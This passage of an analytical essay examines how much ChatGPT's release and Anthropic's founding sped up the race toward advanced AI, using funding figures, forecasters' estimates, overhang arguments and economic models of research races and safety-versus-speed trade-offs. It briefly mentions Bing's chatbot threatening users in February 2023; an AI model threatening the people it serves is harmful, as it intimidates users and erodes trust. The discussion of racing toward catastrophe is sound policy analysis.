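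Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

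A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and more company investment.

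The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview on 29 November.

The report and the interview can both be accurate, because AI may do a large share of the work while the research gets harder, so that Google needs AI just to keep a steady pace. Google also had a reason to avoid reporting a large acceleration in a safety report, since that would raise questions about whether it should release the model, and its chief had a reason to make the laboratory sound fast when talking about new products. The report's finding deserves more weight because it is more specific and based on a stated measurement, but it describes October and can't rule out a change since then.

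If Anthropic has sped up and Google hasn't, the cause is more likely to be something Anthropic does differently than an industry-wide shock, especially one from three years earlier, in 2022.

### How much of this did ChatGPT cause?

ChatGPT's clearest effect in these figures is on spending. Funding for generative AI start-ups rose sharply within a year, while investment in the rest of AI fell, and nothing else explains the timing as well. GPT-4 and the image generators that had become popular in 2022 surely contributed too. The later rise in capital spending is much larger in dollars, but ChatGPT's share of it is harder to estimate because there were new reasons to spend each year.

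The number of competitors grew too. xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023, and Epoch AI's list includes models from all four. Investors' new enthusiasm made it easier to start such companies, though DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund and didn't depend on outside investors. None of the four set any of the thirteen record scores from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI set nine, Google three and Anthropic one. ChatGPT therefore seems to have added more companies close behind the leaders than in the lead.

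Google and others rushed to release chatbots in early 2023, but companies did not start releasing new models steadily until 2024. None of these figures measures how much time companies spent on safety.

Technical progress sped up a lot, but little of the change looks like a direct effect of ChatGPT. The record hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, and the later acceleration is much more consistent with a new training method than with ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT could still have contributed indirectly by bringing in money, users and researchers, without which reasoning models might have taken longer to develop. Estimating that contribution would require knowing how much sooner the extra money produced results, which can't be worked out from the dates when the trends changed.

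## How much sooner did ChatGPT bring advanced AI, and did the gain last?

In early 2023 Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka each guessed how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks and Habryka said eight to sixteen, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano said he hadn't thought about it much, but both gave enough of their reasoning for other people to check it.

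They were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. People disagree about which system would count as the first AGI, but that matters less than usual here because the estimates concern the gap between two arrival dates, one with ChatGPT and one without.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion. He thought about $100 billion of it went into new companies and that large companies spent most of the rest internally. He guessed that the total varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on how well AI products do. Attributing $10 billion to ChatGPT would mean giving it credit for 8–20% of that amount, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

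Christiano replied that if every important cause got this much credit, the causes would add up to far more than the total. OpenAI's existence mattered too, as did the transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's early decision not to build larger models aggressively. He later pointed out a flaw in his own objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So his objection did not rule out a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT.

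Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of Habryka's total, and Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He gave no formula, but if progress rose in proportion to money, a year of 2–5% faster progress would save between 1 and 2.6 weeks. Christiano was therefore assuming that extra money produces much less than a proportional amount of progress. This is reasonable if companies are short of chips and trained researchers, which money can't supply at once. He put the whole effect of the release slightly higher, at one to four weeks, presumably because he thought it had sped up progress in other ways too.

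### Why Habryka's estimate was higher

Habryka guessed that the money ChatGPT brought in would be three to five times as effective at bringing AGI closer as the average dollar of AI investment. Much of the $200–500 billion invested in AI went into applications that do little to advance AGI, whereas he expected a good part of the new money to go straight into building it. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

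Habryka raised his estimate to eight to sixteen weeks to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. A 10% chance that the launch brought AGI forward by a year would alone add about five weeks to the average, even if the most likely effect is tiny. He also assumed that the new money would add to total AI investment and not just replace other AI spending.

Christiano thought replaceability was "a huge correction term". If investors would have put in the same money after seeing GPT-4, ChatGPT only made them do it a few months earlier. He also generally thinks that underlying conditions drive technology, so he gives little weight to Habryka's small chance of a huge effect. Someone who thinks accidents often change history will take that chance more seriously, and this disagreement explains much of the gap between the two estimates. The history of the launch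 gives each of them some support, since OpenAI chose the date because of a rumour but had already trained GPT-4 and was going to release it anyway.

Both men had earlier work or arguments to defend. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by only a few days. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, and he wanted to hold Christiano to account for having doubted it. Later in the discussion, a commenter, apparently Habryka, raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after Reuters reported that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. That report relied on a doubtful figure of 100 million users.

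Critics sometimes cite a much larger number. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 within roughly a year, though he suspected they had overreacted. Forecasters might also move their date by twelve years because they discover existing models are better than they had thought, even if the real date hasn't changed.

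### What if total investment was smaller?

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high. He calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI, each could employ about 55,000 people on it, paying salaries of $300,000 and spending twice that per person on equipment. But each company had only 100,000–200,000 employees in all. He guessed that the total for all the major companies was about $50 billion.

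Neither Christiano nor Habryka worked out how this would change the estimate. Christiano's figures imply 0.4 to 0.5 weeks for each percentage point of extra investment, and the table applies that ratio to $10 billion.

| Total AI investment | $10 billion as a share | AGI arrives sooner by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | 2% | about 1 week |
| $200 billion | 5% | 2–2.5 weeks |
| $100 billion | 10% | 4–5 weeks |
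| $50 billion | 20% | 8–10 weeks |

Applying Christiano's own ratio to the smallest total gives an estimate within Habryka's range. But the estimate in the last row is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the twentieth percentage point of extra money bought as much progress as the first, and Christiano expected diminishing returns.

The $10 billion also came from the larger total. If Habryka had started with $50 billion, his method would have left $12.5 billion to attribute to products, and ChatGPT's 8–20% of that would have been $1–2.5 billion. That is still 2–5% of the total, so the answer would again be one to two weeks. The last row is right only if there is separate evidence that ChatGPT was worth $10 billion.

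It would also be a mistake to multiply the eight to ten weeks by Habryka's multiplier of three to five. He used it because much of his large total had little to do with AGI. The eight-to-ten-week estimate already includes most of that correction because it starts with a smaller total, limited to the companies closest to AGI.

### What the companies went on to spend

Habryka's guess of $100 billion for new companies was close to the figure Stanford's AI Index later gave for private investment in AI in 2023, about $96 billion. His figure for large companies looks too high, since Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had $89 billion in capital spending that year, including buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. The two amounts add up to $185 billion, which leaves out Amazon, governments and researchers' salaries but suggests a true total near the bottom of Habryka's range. Ten billion dollars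 is 5.4% of $185 billion, or a little over two weeks by Christiano's ratio.

The extra $10 billion is harder to find, because the three companies' capital spending and total private investment in AI both changed little in 2023. Much of the new money for generative AI start-ups seems to have come from other kinds of AI. That supports Habryka's view that ChatGPT money was aimed more directly at AGI, but counts against his assumption that it would add to the total. However, interest rates were high, and the total might have fallen further without ChatGPT.

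$10 billion looks too small for later years. Suppose ChatGPT brought the whole later boom forward by three and a half months, the time between its launch and GPT-4's. The three companies' capital spending grew by 53% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. At those rates, starting the boom three and a half months later would have reduced spending by about $15 billion in 2024 and about $30 billion in 2025. ChatGPT would then have been responsible for about $45 billion of extra spending by the end of 2025 at these three companies alone. Yet AGI would come at most three and a half months sooner, because without ChatGPT the same spending would have happened three and a half months later.

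### Could the gain be longer than the head start?

In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant argued that the effects of an early release compound, because it attracts money and talent sooner, which speeds up research, and AI then helps speed up research further. On this view, releasing a product three months early brings AGI forward by at least three months.

The person he was debating, who had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, disagreed. He said research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4. The companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at close to full speed for those few months. He also thought investors respond partly to how good the best visible AI is, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without ChatGPT before it. But newcomers need time to raise money and hire people, so an earlier start helps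 them. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between these two accounts.

His reply is convincing for the first few months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, and money that reached a start-up in January 2023 could not have improved it. A gain of a few weeks therefore seems most likely, with three and a half months as a rough upper limit. The limit would be too low if ChatGPT permanently changed how the companies behave, or if it led someone to found a company that later made a breakthrough nobody else would have made soon. No company founded in 2023 had set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index by the end of 2025.

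### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Even a real gain might not last if moving early only used up an overhang of easy improvements. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

He was writing about language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Little money was going into them at the time, so companies could easily catch up once they became interested. He gave the same ratio elsewhere for making AI look more impressive, which is closer to what ChatGPT did. If half of the gain disappears, Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks falls to four to eight. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks should probably not be halved, because he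 was estimating the overall effect.

Computer chips show how this could work. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train much bigger models next year. After that, their growth depends on how fast the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make more chips and then build more factories.

Faster progress now isn't always offset by slower progress later. Christiano noted that if everything sped up by a day, AGI would come a day sooner. So if some kinds of progress slow later progress, others must speed it up, and he thought more and better chips were among those. Buying up existing chips brings growth forward, but building new factories allows faster growth for years. ChatGPT's popularity gave companies reasons to do both.

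Christiano also thought that a day later on is worth about twice as much as a day now, for both safety research and policy. By that estimate, gaining half a year later would make up for losing a year now. Even so, he thought faster progress had probably been harmful since around GPT-3, though less harmful than people who ignore overhang believe, and good for the world before then.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, rejected the argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It pointed out that using up an overhang means making AI more capable sooner. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking a model to reason step by step. A small circle of hobbyists knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to reason this way. Conjecture thought the delay had slowed progress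 a lot, and that publicising such tricks earlier would have been reckless. Christiano thought people had discovered the trick several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it spread slowly partly because it didn't yet work very well.

Conjecture also argued that on an exponential curve, a small early push has large consequences later. A commenter showed that this is wrong if the consequences are measured in time, because the push brings later progress forward by a fixed amount. If ability doubles every year and a discovery suddenly raises it by 25%, every later milestone comes about four months earlier, whether it is two years away or twenty. The gap in ability keeps growing, but the time gained stays the same unless the push also attracts investment that would otherwise never have come.

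There is little historical evidence that technologies rebound strongly after a delay. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs for a technology that stopped because of an outside event and then caught up quickly. The best example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't resume significantly until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines that engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. The record then rose very fast for two years but didn't quite return to the old trend.

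This is only weak evidence about ChatGPT, because AI Impacts was studying bans and long pauses. It suggested that technologies don't catch up after a ban because investors lose interest, skilled people leave, and governments rarely lift a ban completely. None of that would have happened if OpenAI had waited until March to release a chatbot. Most of the researchers and money would still have been there to make up some of the lost time.

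### Altman's version of the argument

Three months after ChatGPT's launch, Sam Altman defended moving quickly with a version of the overhang argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that the safest future is one in which AGI comes soon but then improves slowly. He thought an early arrival made slow improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

Altman's overhang is computing power. Chips get better and more plentiful every year, so the later someone discovers how to build AGI, the more hardware will be ready for it. One reader explained that after a ten-year pause in research, the first AGI might run on a small group of computers or even a laptop. Many people could then build one, and its makers could improve it quickly by adding more machines. If AGI instead arrives while it still needs nearly all the computing power anyone can afford, its makers will have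 to wait for new data centres before making it much larger.

Another reader thought Altman had this backwards. Companies in 2023 were spending far less on computing power than they could have, so an AGI built then would have had the most room to grow. The two readers were imagining different kinds of delay. A long halt in research while chips keep improving creates an overhang, but during an ordinary delay companies keep training larger models and use up the spare capacity.

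Alexander tried to work out why OpenAI might believe in going faster, though he hadn't asked anyone there. He thought the plan would work only if losing time now gained time later, the later time was much more valuable, and everyone involved behaved well when it came. He doubted all three conditions. OpenAI's lead over its rivals had lasted only months each time, and safety researchers told him they already had plenty to study in existing models. He also noticed that OpenAI wasn't giving society time to adapt between releases.

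The argument became harder to believe about a year later, when Altman was trying to raise money for chip manufacturing. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* pointed out that more chips would create the computing power he had warned about. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. That is more than six times what Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent on buildings and equipment that year, although companies pay for such deals over several years and OpenAI may never use the full amount.

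The spending boom that ChatGPT helped to start has probably made Altman's overhang larger. If someone discovers a much more efficient way to build AGI, the world will have far more hardware ready for it than it had in 2023. One can still defend Altman on the grounds that chips serving customers aren't idle, and that a company that has already bought all it can afford will find it harder to expand suddenly. But the company could switch those chips to the better method within days, whereas new data centres take years to build.

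The spending figures also don't yet show a slowdown that would cancel the time gained. If companies had used up their easy growth in 2023, spending or progress should have slowed afterwards, but both sped up in 2024 and 2025. Without ChatGPT, they might have started lower and risen even more steeply. A slowdown might also come later, when companies run short of electricity, chip factories or money. For now, there is more reason to think that a small gain has lasted than that it has disappeared.

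### Did earlier alarm bring earlier rules?

Defenders of early release also say it gave the world an early warning. Alexander described the hope that a weak AI would do something frightening years before a strong one could do real damage, giving governments and companies time to respond. Christiano thought that government policy on AI depends largely on what AI can visibly do. The forum participant with ties to both companies made a similar point about ChatGPT. Publicity may affect politicians more directly than it affects research, so a later launch might have delayed regulation more than AGI.

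Bing's chatbot threatened users in February 2023, but this first warning had little effect. Alexander noted that people laughed it off because nobody was hurt. He guessed that the embarrassment had pushed OpenAI towards the promises in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which include independent audits before new releases, but those promises were vague about when they would apply.

The response became more serious over the following months. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March, and OpenAI made changes and restored it four weeks later. In May Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement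 comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety.

All of this came after GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and only Italy's order was specifically about ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would soon have caused the same investment even without ChatGPT, it would soon have caused the same alarm too. In that case, ChatGPT brought the warning forward by about three and a half months.

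The time between the public warning and the arrival of AGI is what matters for safety. If ChatGPT brought the warning forward by 15 weeks and AGI by one to four, as Christiano estimated, that interval grew by 11 to 14 weeks. On Habryka's estimate, it grew by seven weeks at best and shrank by one at worst. This calculation is generous to ChatGPT, because safety researchers were already at work before the public noticed, and they lost time whenever AGI came closer.

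An early warning also does little good if the response doesn't last. Biden's order required companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, six months before xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took five times that many operations to train. The European Union's AI Act has lasted longer, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and six days after ChatGPT's launch, member states agreed on a draft that already covered general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added specific duties for the makers of large models in June 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably made those duties stricter, but Europe was going to regulate AI without them.

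## What did Anthropic's founding add to the competition?

Anthropic began to affect the race before the rumour that led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. Its founders worked for OpenAI until the end of 2020 and competed with it from 2021. At first this only moved people from one company to another. Whether it also sped up research depends on how much OpenAI lost, how much new money Anthropic attracted, and whether someone else would have filled the same role if Anthropic hadn't been founded.

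### The split from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. OpenAI (2020) presented the split as friendly. Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman hoped for a collaborative relationship, and Amodei told staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. At least eleven employees left to establish Anthropic, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Several had worked on GPT-3.

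In May 2021, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) gave a less friendly account of the split. It reported that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after disagreements about the company's direction. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 had created tension between research and commercial interests.

Amodei spoke more bluntly about leaving OpenAI in 2026. In February he told Nikhil Kamath that he and his co-founders had believed AI models would keep improving as companies made them larger, and that OpenAI's leaders were starting to agree. But he wasn't convinced that they were serious about building them "in the right way", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). In a June Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders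 to be honest about their values and motives. Disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, he said, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too.

The farewell message and the later interviews are both suspect. In 2020 neither side wanted a public quarrel, and by 2026 the two companies were competing for customers and investors, so Amodei had a reason to make OpenAI look untrustworthy. Better evidence comes from notes Amodei kept while at OpenAI, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in The New Yorker. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes part of their article in *OpenAI #16*.

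OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it if that rival came close to building AGI first. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June Amodei found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this, but Mira Murati testified in court that he told different people opposite things, which makes Amodei's account easier to believe.

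The clause was meant to prevent a race between two safety-conscious companies. Amodei fought to keep it, but left eighteen months later to start a second such company.

Karen Hao's reporting supports distrust as a motive but adds another. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she writes that Amodei saw Altman's behaviour as immoral and a possible danger to humanity. Elsewhere in the book, she says Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. One of the people who left told her the group had to hurry because the cost of training a frontier model kept rising and a new company would soon be unable to catch up.

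All this makes it hard to believe that the founders would have stayed at OpenAI if they hadn't started Anthropic. They might have stayed and argued if they had only disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but people who thought their chief executive was dishonest would probably have left anyway, to join another laboratory or start something smaller.

### The first $124 million

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about the dangers of AI. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Five years later, the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Hassabis had also been an early investor.

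Anthropic (2021) said it would use the money for research that needed a lot of computing power, to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and control. Amodei expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but he also said the goal was to build more capable systems and then deploy them. Careful readers of the announcement had some warning that Anthropic might one day sell products, although OpenAI's message five months earlier had suggested a quieter project.

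The sum was large for a research group without a product, but it was an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI two years before.

### When does another laboratory bring a discovery sooner?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied races to make a discovery. In the simplest model, each laboratory has a fixed chance of success per year, however long it has been trying. If the laboratories succeed independently, the average wait for the first success is one divided by the sum of their success rates.

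Suppose three equal laboratories each have a yearly rate of 0.1. Their combined rate is 0.3, so the average wait is 3.3 years. A fourth laboratory of the same size, with new money and new people, raises the combined rate to 0.4 and cuts the average wait to 2.5 years.

Now suppose that one of the three laboratories splits in half and nobody brings in anything new. If a laboratory's output is proportional to its size, each half has a rate of 0.05 and the wait stays at 3.3 years. But large laboratories may be less efficient, because people duplicate work or wait for approval. If output grows with the square root of size, each half produces about 71% of what the whole laboratory did, and the wait falls to 2.9 years. Large laboratories may instead be more efficient, for instance because some experiments need a huge number of chips. In that case, the split delays the discovery.

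| Situation | Combined yearly rate | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three equal laboratories | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| A fourth, with new resources | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| One splits in half, output proportional to size | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| One splits in half, output grows with the square root of size | 0.34 | 2.9 years |
| One splits in half, output grows with size to the power 1.5 | 0.27 | 3.7 years |

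An uneven split has less effect than an even one. If a tenth of one laboratory leaves to form another, the square-root rule gives a wait of 3.1 years. A new laboratory also has less effect when there are already more competitors. At these rates, a second laboratory shortens the wait by five years, a fourth by ten months and an eleventh by about one month.

The model also assumes that the laboratories' chances of success are independent, which is doubtful for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their researchers had trained together and believed in the same approach, so they were likely to succeed at the same things at about the same time. If half of the fourth laboratory's successes only repeat what a rival has just done, adding that laboratory cuts the wait to 2.9 years instead of 2.5.

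A bigger problem is that building frontier AI isn't much like a lottery. If Amodei was right that progress comes mainly from larger training runs, the date of a breakthrough depends on when some company can afford a large enough one. In that case, the size of the biggest budget matters more than the number of companies. The computing power used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a leading laboratory that lost half its computing power would fall six months behind schedule. The founders' theory therefore implies that dividing OpenAI's resources should have slowed progress at the frontier.

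When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI lost people but kept its Microsoft computers, and Anthropic bought computing power with new money. Anthropic's founding therefore falls somewhere between the case of a fourth laboratory with new resources and the case of an uneven split, and it moved closer to the first case as Anthropic raised more money.

### Do the other laboratories then work harder?

The analysis so far assumes that existing laboratories carry on as before when a new one arrives. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models how they might react. Each firm in his model pays for all its research at the start, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A new rival lowers an existing firm's chance of winning but not the cost of its research programme, so the firm chooses a smaller programme.

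Even so, Loury found that the first discovery comes sooner. If a fourth laboratory entered and each one cut its effort enough to lower its rate from 0.1 to 0.09, the combined rate would still rise from 0.3 to 0.36, and the average wait would be 2.8 years. The extra competitor would delay the discovery only if each laboratory's rate fell below 0.075, and Loury showed that this doesn't happen as long as firms react only mildly to each other's spending.

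Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite reaction. Their firms pay an entry fee and then running costs until one of them succeeds. A new rival still lowers each firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time the firm expects to pay running costs and makes a slow programme less likely to win. Each firm therefore spends more per year. If each firm's success rate rose to 0.11 per year, the expected wait for the first success would be 2.3 years.

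AI companies pay salaries and electricity bills as they go, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's model, but they also sign data centre contracts years in advance, which is closer to Loury's. In both models, an extra competitor brings the discovery forward, but the models differ on whether the existing laboratories add to that effect or soften it.

Both models assume that the winner takes the whole prize, which fits AI badly. OpenAI had no exclusive right to chatbots, and several companies had released their own within months. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reviewed decades of theory and found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor can keep others out. It generally weakens that incentive when rivals can introduce the same thing, because each firm expects a smaller share of the reward. The evidence from real industries is more favourable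 to competition, with little evidence that monopolies are better at creating new products and some evidence that competitive markets are.

Gilbert also explains why a newcomer can matter more than its size suggests. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist who innovates partly replaces its own profits. If Google earns 100 from search and would earn 120 in total after introducing a chatbot, it gains only 20. A start-up with no existing profits would gain the full 50 from a chatbot that earned 50, so it has a stronger incentive to release one. This describes Google's reluctance to release LaMDA fairly well. But OpenAI came first and also had no search business to protect, so Anthropic added less than OpenAI had.

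### More competitors and less care

An extra laboratory can make a race more dangerous without making it much faster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice*, an early mathematical model of competition to build advanced AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's care.

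In a simple model of the race, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, everyone knows everyone else's skill, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The runner-up then has nothing to lose by taking no care, so the leader can take only as much care as the size of its lead without falling behind. Going from three teams to four shrinks the average lead from a quarter to a fifth and raises the average chance of disaster from 75% to 80%. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show why having more teams at the front leaves less room for caution.

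How the teams feel about each other matters at least as much. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and each team thinks a rival's safe victory is only half as bad as a disaster, the leader can set its level of care at 0.4 instead of 0.2, because the runner-up would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's abilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has to take less care.

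Anthropic's founding looks bad on all these counts. It created a new team near the front of the race, whose leaders deeply distrusted their rival OpenAI and knew its work from the inside. According to Hao, Amodei regularly said "unlike Sam" or "unlike OpenAI" in company updates.

Relations with Google were much warmer. Amodei told Bloomberg that he had known Hassabis for 15 years and that the two companies "swap safety ideas all the time". Hassabis and Google both own part of Anthropic, so they would profit from its success and have less reason to fear losing to it, although no one outside the companies can tell how much this changes the companies' decisions.

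Anthropic's defenders can also object that the model treats all teams as equally willing to take risks. If one team cares much more about safety than the others and can still win, its arrival may reduce the danger. Critics can reply that in the same model, a team that takes a lot of care needs a large lead, and Anthropic started behind.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studied a different decision: when to release a product that is still improving. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, so each firm wants to release just before its rival. Suppose a product closes the gap to its best possible quality at a rate of 50% a year, money loses 10% of its value a year, and the first firm to release gets 60% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a firm with no rival would wait 3.6 years and release at 83% of the best quality, while two competing firms would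 each release after 1.1 years, at 44%.

Qi concluded that every additional developer makes early release more tempting. OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT before Anthropic's chatbot is a good example. But OpenAI already had rivals before Anthropic existed, and the largest change in Qi's model presumably comes from gaining a first rival. Qi also assumes that a better AI model is always safer. People who worry about advanced AI often fear that the most capable models will be the most dangerous. If they are right, releasing a weak chatbot early does less harm than Qi's model implies.

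### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI lost its head of research and at least ten other employees, several of them unusually influential. Their departure should have slowed OpenAI in the short run, but any slowdown is hard to see in its results. It released InstructGPT about a year later and finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It might have done both sooner if they had stayed, but there is no evidence of how much sooner.

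OpenAI also replaced some of the safety staff it had lost. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes how effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, was growing quickly and had taken up the dangers of AI as a cause. Funding for AI safety linked to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than $50 million a year over the previous seven years. Its online forums encouraged people to take jobs at the major laboratories, and the new recruits joined both Anthropic and OpenAI's safety staff.

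Anthropic's founding brought additional researchers into frontier AI development. Some of its early employees would otherwise have been at OpenAI or DeepMind, but others would have been doing safety research outside the frontier companies or working in another field. Its reputation for taking safety seriously meant it could hire people who would have refused to work for its competitors.

The effect of one more employer on salaries is easier to predict than its effect on research. When two companies bid for the same engineer, her pay rises, but she still does one person's work. Over several years, higher pay draws more people into the field, so the additional employer eventually increases the total amount of research done.

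### New money, and another buyer of chips

Anthropic was still small when ChatGPT came out. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, had led its second funding round in 2022, contributing $500 million. Anthropic had around 40 employees at the time. If it was then producing about a fifth as much as an established laboratory, adding it to the three laboratories in the worked example would have cut the average wait from 3.3 years to 3.1.

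The largest sums came later. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI’s valuation*. That was more than 500 times as much as it raised in its first round. Particle.news, a news aggregator, summarised reports that Google planned to invest another $10 billion, which could rise to $40 billion if Anthropic met certain targets. It also summarised reports that Anthropic had agreed to spend about $200 billion on Google's cloud services over five years.

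Anthropic's founding did not add all of this money to AI. Amazon competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, so it had a strong reason to find a partner of its own once Microsoft had OpenAI. Without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have backed another laboratory or spent more on its own models. Google could have given Google DeepMind the computing power that it sold to Anthropic. If the reported figures are right, Google will also receive at least five times as much from Anthropic in cloud fees as it invests in this latest plan, which makes Anthropic a very large customer as well as an investment.

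The supply of chips limits how much even new money can speed up research. Suppose a fourth laboratory raises the demand for chips by a third, but factories can produce only 10% more that year. Prices rise, and the other laboratories get fewer chips than they wanted. If research grows in proportion to the chip supply, the combined rate in the worked example rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and the wait falls to 3.0 years rather than the 2.5 years possible if supply had met demand.

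The critics point out that the shortage doesn't last, because higher prices lead manufacturers to expand. Anthropic's demand has become large enough to matter. Amodei said in June 2026 that the company had been planning for its computing power to grow tenfold a year, more than twice as fast as the largest training runs have grown. Much of that computing power serves customers, but their payments also finance the next models.

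In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic's founding added a small, well-qualified research group to the competition. From 2023, it gave investors who had missed OpenAI a second company with a record of building frontier models. Much of that later effect depended on both the founding and the demand that ChatGPT revealed, so neither explains all of it alone.

### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism of the founding came in 2025 from a member of the AI safety community who regretted the community's support for Anthropic. He openly presented his case as one side of the argument. He called the founders "moderate accelerationists". He argued that they had sped up AI twice, first by enlarging OpenAI's language models and then by starting a competitor, and that together these steps did more harm than any later safety work could make up for.

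He saw a pattern in how the frontier laboratories were founded. Investors who worried about AI helped to fund DeepMind, which then sold itself to Google. Altman and Musk distrusted DeepMind under Google and founded OpenAI, which came to depend on Microsoft. The Amodeis distrusted OpenAI under Altman and founded Anthropic, which came to depend on Amazon. Each time, the founders recruited people who cared about safety and promised to do better than the last company, but they also added another competitor.

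A leaked 2023 investor presentation gave him further evidence. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than the best AI of the day. Some supporters felt misled because they had believed the company would stay behind the frontier. Measured by training compute, though, Anthropic was planning to catch up. It expected to need about 10²⁵ operations to train the model, and OpenAI had probably used twice as many for GPT-4.

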